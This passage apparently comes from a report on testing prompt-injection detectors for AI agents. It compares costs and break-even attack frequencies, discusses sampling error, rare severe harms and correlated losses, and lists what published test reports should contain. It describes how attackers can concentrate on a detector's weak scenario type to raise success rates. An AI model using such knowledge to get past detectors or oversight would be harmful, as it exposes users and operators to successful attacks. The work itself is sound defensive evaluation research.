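| 1 in 100,000 | $600 | $4,099 | $10,038 | No detector |
| 1 in 10,000 | $6,000 | $4,995 | $10,379 | Detector A |
| 1 in 1,000 | $60,000 | $13,946 | $13,790 | Detector B, barely |
| 1 in 100 | $600,000 | $103,460 | $47,900 | Detector B |

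Using no detector is best when fewer than about one task in 12,500 contains an attack. Detector A is best between that frequency and about one in 1,030, and Detector B is best when attacks are more common than that. Detector B is safer at every frequency, in the sense that fewer attacks succeed, but when attacks are rare its extra false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents.

Detector A would have looked better throughout if the detectors had been compared only on recall or only on cost per attack caught. *ADR* (2026), a study of detection for company agents, reports cost per attack caught alongside cost per task. At one attack in 100 tasks, each attack caught costs about $14 in alerts with Detector A and $22 with Detector B, although Detector B is less than half as expensive overall. Cost per attack caught is useful for planning a review team, but it counts stopping an attack that the agent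 would have ignored as much as stopping one that would have succeeded.

The operator also has to allow for sampling error in the inputs. If the success rates came from 200 attacked scenarios, the 3% and 1% represent six and two successful attacks. If Detector B's true rate were 2.5% instead of 1%, it would become cheaper than Detector A only at about one attack in 275 tasks. Testers can repeat the whole calculation on each bootstrap sample and report how often each option is cheapest. With the original success rates, a tenfold increase in the cost of a successful attack, to $30,000, would lower the break-even attack rate to about one in 10,000 tasks.

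### What the sum leaves out

The operator rarely knows the attack frequency to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size is enough to change the choice. The frequency may also change after release, since attackers have a reason to send more messages to an agent that is easy to exploit. Publishing the frequencies at which the choice changes is therefore better than publishing one total.

The cost per alert isn't fixed either, because reviewers may become careless when attacks are rare and most alerts are false.

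Rare, severe harms can account for most of the average cost of a successful attack without appearing in the test. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 costs $5 million. That adds $5,000 to the average, more than the $3,000 assumed for all the others, yet a test with eight successful attacks would include such a case less than 1% of the time. Kaur calculates that if a harm's starting rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without that harm can't double the odds that the rate has been halved. For such harms, operators need other evidence, such as a hard limit on what the agent can do. Testers can at least sort successful attacks by severity, as Anthropic did when its staff checked by hand that every successful browser attack was in a low-severity scenario.

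The formula also assumes that attacks are spread over tasks in the same way as in the test, but a real attacker who finds a weak spot will keep using it. Suppose Detector A's 3% is the same for every kind of task, while Detector B's 1% comes entirely from one kind. That kind makes up 2% of the test, and half of the attacks in it work. If attackers move to it, Detector B's cost at one attack in 1,000 rises from $13,790 to about $160,000, and Detector A's stays the same. Reporting the result for the worst group of scenarios next to the average would reveal this, provided the test includes the weak spot. Chu found no benchmark that covers attacks that build up over several sessions.

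Losses may also arrive all at once. Matsuoka points out that the usual assumption that failures are independent doesn't hold when exposure is widely shared. When thousands of people use the same mail agent, one message that works on it can work in many inboxes on the same day. The expected loss may be the same as for scattered attacks, but an operator who could absorb those losses over time might not survive them together.

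### What a report has to include

Readers can check very little of this unless the testers publish the right counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but it reported the number of prompts rather than the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a single response was harmful. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, says consistent practices in this area are only beginning to emerge.

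For an agent with a detector, a report needs at least these items:

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings of the model, agent and safeguards, and what happens after a flag | Tell whether the tested system is the one in use |
| The attacker's access, knowledge, feedback, training and number of tries | Compare the result with other tests |
| The same attacker's result with the safeguards off | Judge whether a failed search means anything |
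| The endpoint, with separate counts of invalid runs and clarification requests | See what counts as a success |
| Whole-number counts of scenarios, attempts and successes, for each scenario | Recompute the rates, the clustering and the worst case |
| The severity of each successful attack | Replace the average cost with their own |
| The detector's threshold, its recall on all attacks and on working ones, and its false positive rate | Apply the results at another attack frequency |
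| Benign utility and utility under attack in every configuration | Place the system on the plot |
| Intervals, with the method, the resampled unit and whether they are one-sided | Judge whether a difference could be chance |
| The hypotheses and decision rule fixed before the test, and any later changes | Recognize a result that the testers selected afterward |

Most of the counts fit in one file with a row for each run. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* publishes such records, along with the plan written beforehand and a log of departures from it. When its researchers found grading errors, they kept the original scores next to the corrected ones so readers can see how much the scores changed.
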